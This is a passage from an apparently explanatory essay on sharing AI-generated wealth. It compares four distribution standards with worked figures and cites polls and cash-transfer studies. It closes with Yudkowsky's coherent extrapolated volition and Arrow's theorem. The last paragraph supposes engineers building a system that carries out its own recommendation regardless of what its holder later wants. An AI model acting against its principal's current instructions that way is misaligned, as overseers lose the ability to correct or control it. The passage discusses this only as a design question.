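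A guaranteed job might not give people what they hope for. If Maria went back to driving a bus that could drive itself, she would have somewhere to go each morning, but her passengers would know they did not need her. But people already respect grandparents, volunteers and amateur footballers, who don't have to do anything better than a machine.

### The same money under four standards

Sanders's fund would pay out about $350 billion a year. People who agree that the public should have this money could still disagree about how to divide it.

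In a simplified country of 340 million people, a decent life costs $20,000 a year. Ten million people have $10,000 a year, 30 million have $16,000 and everyone else has at least $30,000. Worldwide, the basics cost $1,800 a year per person. 700 million people have $600 a year, 2 billion have $1,500 and the other 5.5 billion have more than $1,800. The table shows who would receive the $350 billion under four standards.

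| Standard | Within the country | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1,030 for each person | $43 for each person |
| Enough for everyone | $10,000 for each of the 10 million poorest and $4,000 for each of the next 30 million, with $130 billion left over | $300 for each of about 1.2 billion people just below the line |
| Priority to the worst off | $13,250 for each of the 10 million poorest and $7,250 for each of the next 30 million | $500 for each of the 700 million poorest |
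| Reward for contribution or risk | $70,000 for each of 5 million investors, engineers and suppliers | $50,000 each, once 2 million foreign contributors are included |

Equal shares are simple, and no official has to judge who deserves what. They fit the idea that AI belongs to everyone because it is built on shared human knowledge. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 46% of respondents chose that idea as the best reason for sharing, while 32% preferred to see the money as compensation for lost jobs. But equal shares give a billionaire as much as a homeless person.

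Some people think everyone should have enough to live on decently, and that inequality above that level matters much less. Within the country, the money covers everyone's needs, and this standard doesn't determine how to use the remaining $130 billion. Worldwide, there is too little money to bring everyone up to that level. If the aim is then for as many people as possible to have enough, the money goes to those who are nearly there, and the very poorest get nothing.

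Strict priority to the worst off avoids that result, because it means always helping the poorest person first. But it also means denying a large benefit to millions of fairly poor people if the money could help someone poorer even a little. A milder version gives a gain more weight the poorer the person is, but a big enough gain to others can still outweigh a small gain to the poorest.

Rewarding contribution or risk appeals to people who think that investors and engineers deserve what they created, or that nobody would build such systems without expecting a reward. But contributions are hard to trace, since the systems learned from centuries of other people's writing. And while investors risk their money, everyone on Earth bears some of the risk if a superintelligent system could cause a disaster, which is an argument for paying everyone.

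Whether benefits are shared within one country or worldwide can matter more than which standard is used to divide them. Under strict priority, the $13,250 that would go to one of the country's poorest citizens could instead provide $500 each for 26 people who live on $600 a year. One argument for favouring the citizen is that people owe more to those who share their laws and taxes. The common good principle favours sharing worldwide, and O'Keefe warns that governments tend to spend taxes mainly on their own voters.

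Among the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents, 64% would have a global fund start in the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused the poverty there, and 55% would rather give more to fewer people in real need than spread the money thinly.

Polls show wide support among Americans for sharing the wealth from AI. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favour a direct financial benefit for everyone. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 69% wanted to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*. Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* reported that support was still 64% when the question named Sanders as the proposer.

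The way pollsters ask the question affects the answers. When Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose any of seven policies, a dividend from taxing AI companies was the most popular, but only 40% picked it. The policy group CSAIP tested 79 ideas on 56,000 people, who read short arguments for and against each one. Its report, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), found that help with jobs and training kept more support than taxes or public ownership, which fits the preference for work in the international survey.

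### People who are not born yet

Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters then created the permanent fund, partly to save some of the oil money for future residents (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*).

A $7 trillion fund that earned 5% a year after inflation could pay out $350 billion a year forever. If it paid out 7% instead, people alive today would get $490 billion in the first year, but the fund would shrink by 2% a year. After 50 years, the payment would have fallen to about $180 billion.

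Giving priority to the worst off might allow the larger payment, though equal shares for every generation would rule it out. If incomes grew by 5% a year, people in 50 years would be more than eleven times richer than people today, so saving for them would move money from poorer people to richer ones.

Future people have a stronger claim to things that growth cannot replace, such as land and perhaps resources in space. If the present generation divided all of these among private owners, anyone born later would have only what the owners chose to leave or sell. A single grant of shares to everyone alive today would also leave out people born later. Alaska's dividend includes new people automatically, because each child receives a separate payment and newcomers can qualify after a year.

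### What money has done for people who received it

In a trial with the research organisation OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. The participants were 21 to 40 years old, and Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, records that 58% of them were employed.

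Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that people who received the larger payment worked one or two hours a week less than the control group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share of recipients who were working or looking for work was 3.9 percentage points lower. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 29 cents less from other sources.

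Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs, even though they could afford to search for longer, and did not spend more time on child care, exercise or improving their skills. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

So $1,000 a month did not make most people stop working, but it did not make them happier for long either. The participants knew that the payments would end, so a permanent income might affect happiness differently.

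Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to everyone in the state, so no Alaskans can serve as a control group. Jones and Marinescu instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had closely resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

Earlier research on lottery winners suggested that the dividend should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend did discourage some work, but that people spent the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more staff. Fully automated shops and restaurants would meet the extra demand with more machines, so this hiring would disappear.

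Losing a job seems to hurt people more than the lost pay alone would. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Winkelmann and Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that unemployment lowered their satisfaction with life far more than the fall in income could explain. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam and colleagues offered some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh paid work and gave others the same amount of money without requiring work. The paid work improved mental well-being much more than the money alone did.

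But some of the harm may come from failing to do what other people expect. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although little about their lives changed except that they were no longer expected to have a job.

If that is the main reason unemployment hurts, people might be content in a society where no one worked. If people mainly miss being useful, such a society could be worse for them than unemployment is now, because they could not hope to find another job. The studies cannot separate these possibilities, because everyone in them lived in an economy that needed human work. That includes the retired Germans, who had reached an age when society expects people to stop working. The recipients in the American trial could also go back to work if the money ran out, and they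 had the same vote as everyone else.

### Letting the system decide

If a superintelligent system understands ethics and economics better than any person, perhaps it could work out the fair distribution itself. The idea has some public appeal. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 38% of respondents agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about AI's impact on their lives, and 28% disagreed.

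A capable system could settle some of the factual disputes. Several people in that survey opposed a guaranteed income because they expected it to lead to idleness, drink and drugs, while others thought it would free people to do meaningful things. Good predictions might change some minds. But they would not settle which values the system should follow, a question that Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate from the technical side of alignment.

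*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests how a system might choose. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this can help Fred by giving him box B, which he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted a system to do something similar for all of humanity. It would model people's minds and predict what they would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". It would then act where these predicted wishes agreed and leave people's options open where they did not.

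The system would weigh how strong and clear people's wishes were, as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. It would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future than to prevent a bad one. Yudkowsky saw the method as a starting point that humanity's improved wishes could replace, and he warned that he might abandon it himself.

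Under this method, the system might find that nearly everyone would want to prevent starvation. But if people still disagreed about whether to give equal shares or reward contribution after learning all the facts, it would leave that choice to them.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that combining people's preferences is a problem of logic as well as of intelligence. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

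- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Suppose three groups of equal size score three of the standards from 0 to 10.

| | Enough for everyone | Equal shares | Reward for contribution |
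|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 15 | 12 |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer enough for everyone over equal shares. Groups 1 and 2 prefer equal shares over rewards, and groups 2 and 3 prefer rewards over enough for everyone. Each standard loses to another by two groups to one, so there is no majority ranking for a superintelligent system to find.

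Arrow's theorem does not make Yudkowsky's proposal impossible. People's improved wishes might agree, and the system would use how strongly people hold their wishes as well as how they rank them. "Enough for everyone" has the highest total score in the table. But if the system decided that group 2 cared twice as much about the whole issue and doubled its scores, "equal shares" would win by 25 to 17. The system might learn to measure how strongly people feel, but whether stronger feelings should count for more is still a moral choice.

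Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to include. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, includes every living person. It leaves out animals and the dead, partly because they cannot withdraw their support from the project. Future generations would count only to the extent that living people cared about them. A reader replies that others could argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived or will live. The reader adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

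Arbital also describes a safeguard in case most people's improved wishes turn out to be cruel, such as a wish to own artificial beings as slaves. The system would work out the improved wishes of the project's contributors, which could be used to veto the result for humanity. That might prevent a disaster, but it would give the contributors a power nobody else had.

The holder could ignore even perfect advice. If the system recommended giving away 90% of its income, the holder could tell it to help keep everything instead, and an aligned system would obey. Engineers could build the system to carry out its recommendation regardless of what the holder wanted by then. But the holder would have to agree to this before knowing the recommendation, and would be tempted to look first. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build such a system, look at the future it has planned for them, and are horrified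 to find no glorious deaths in battle.
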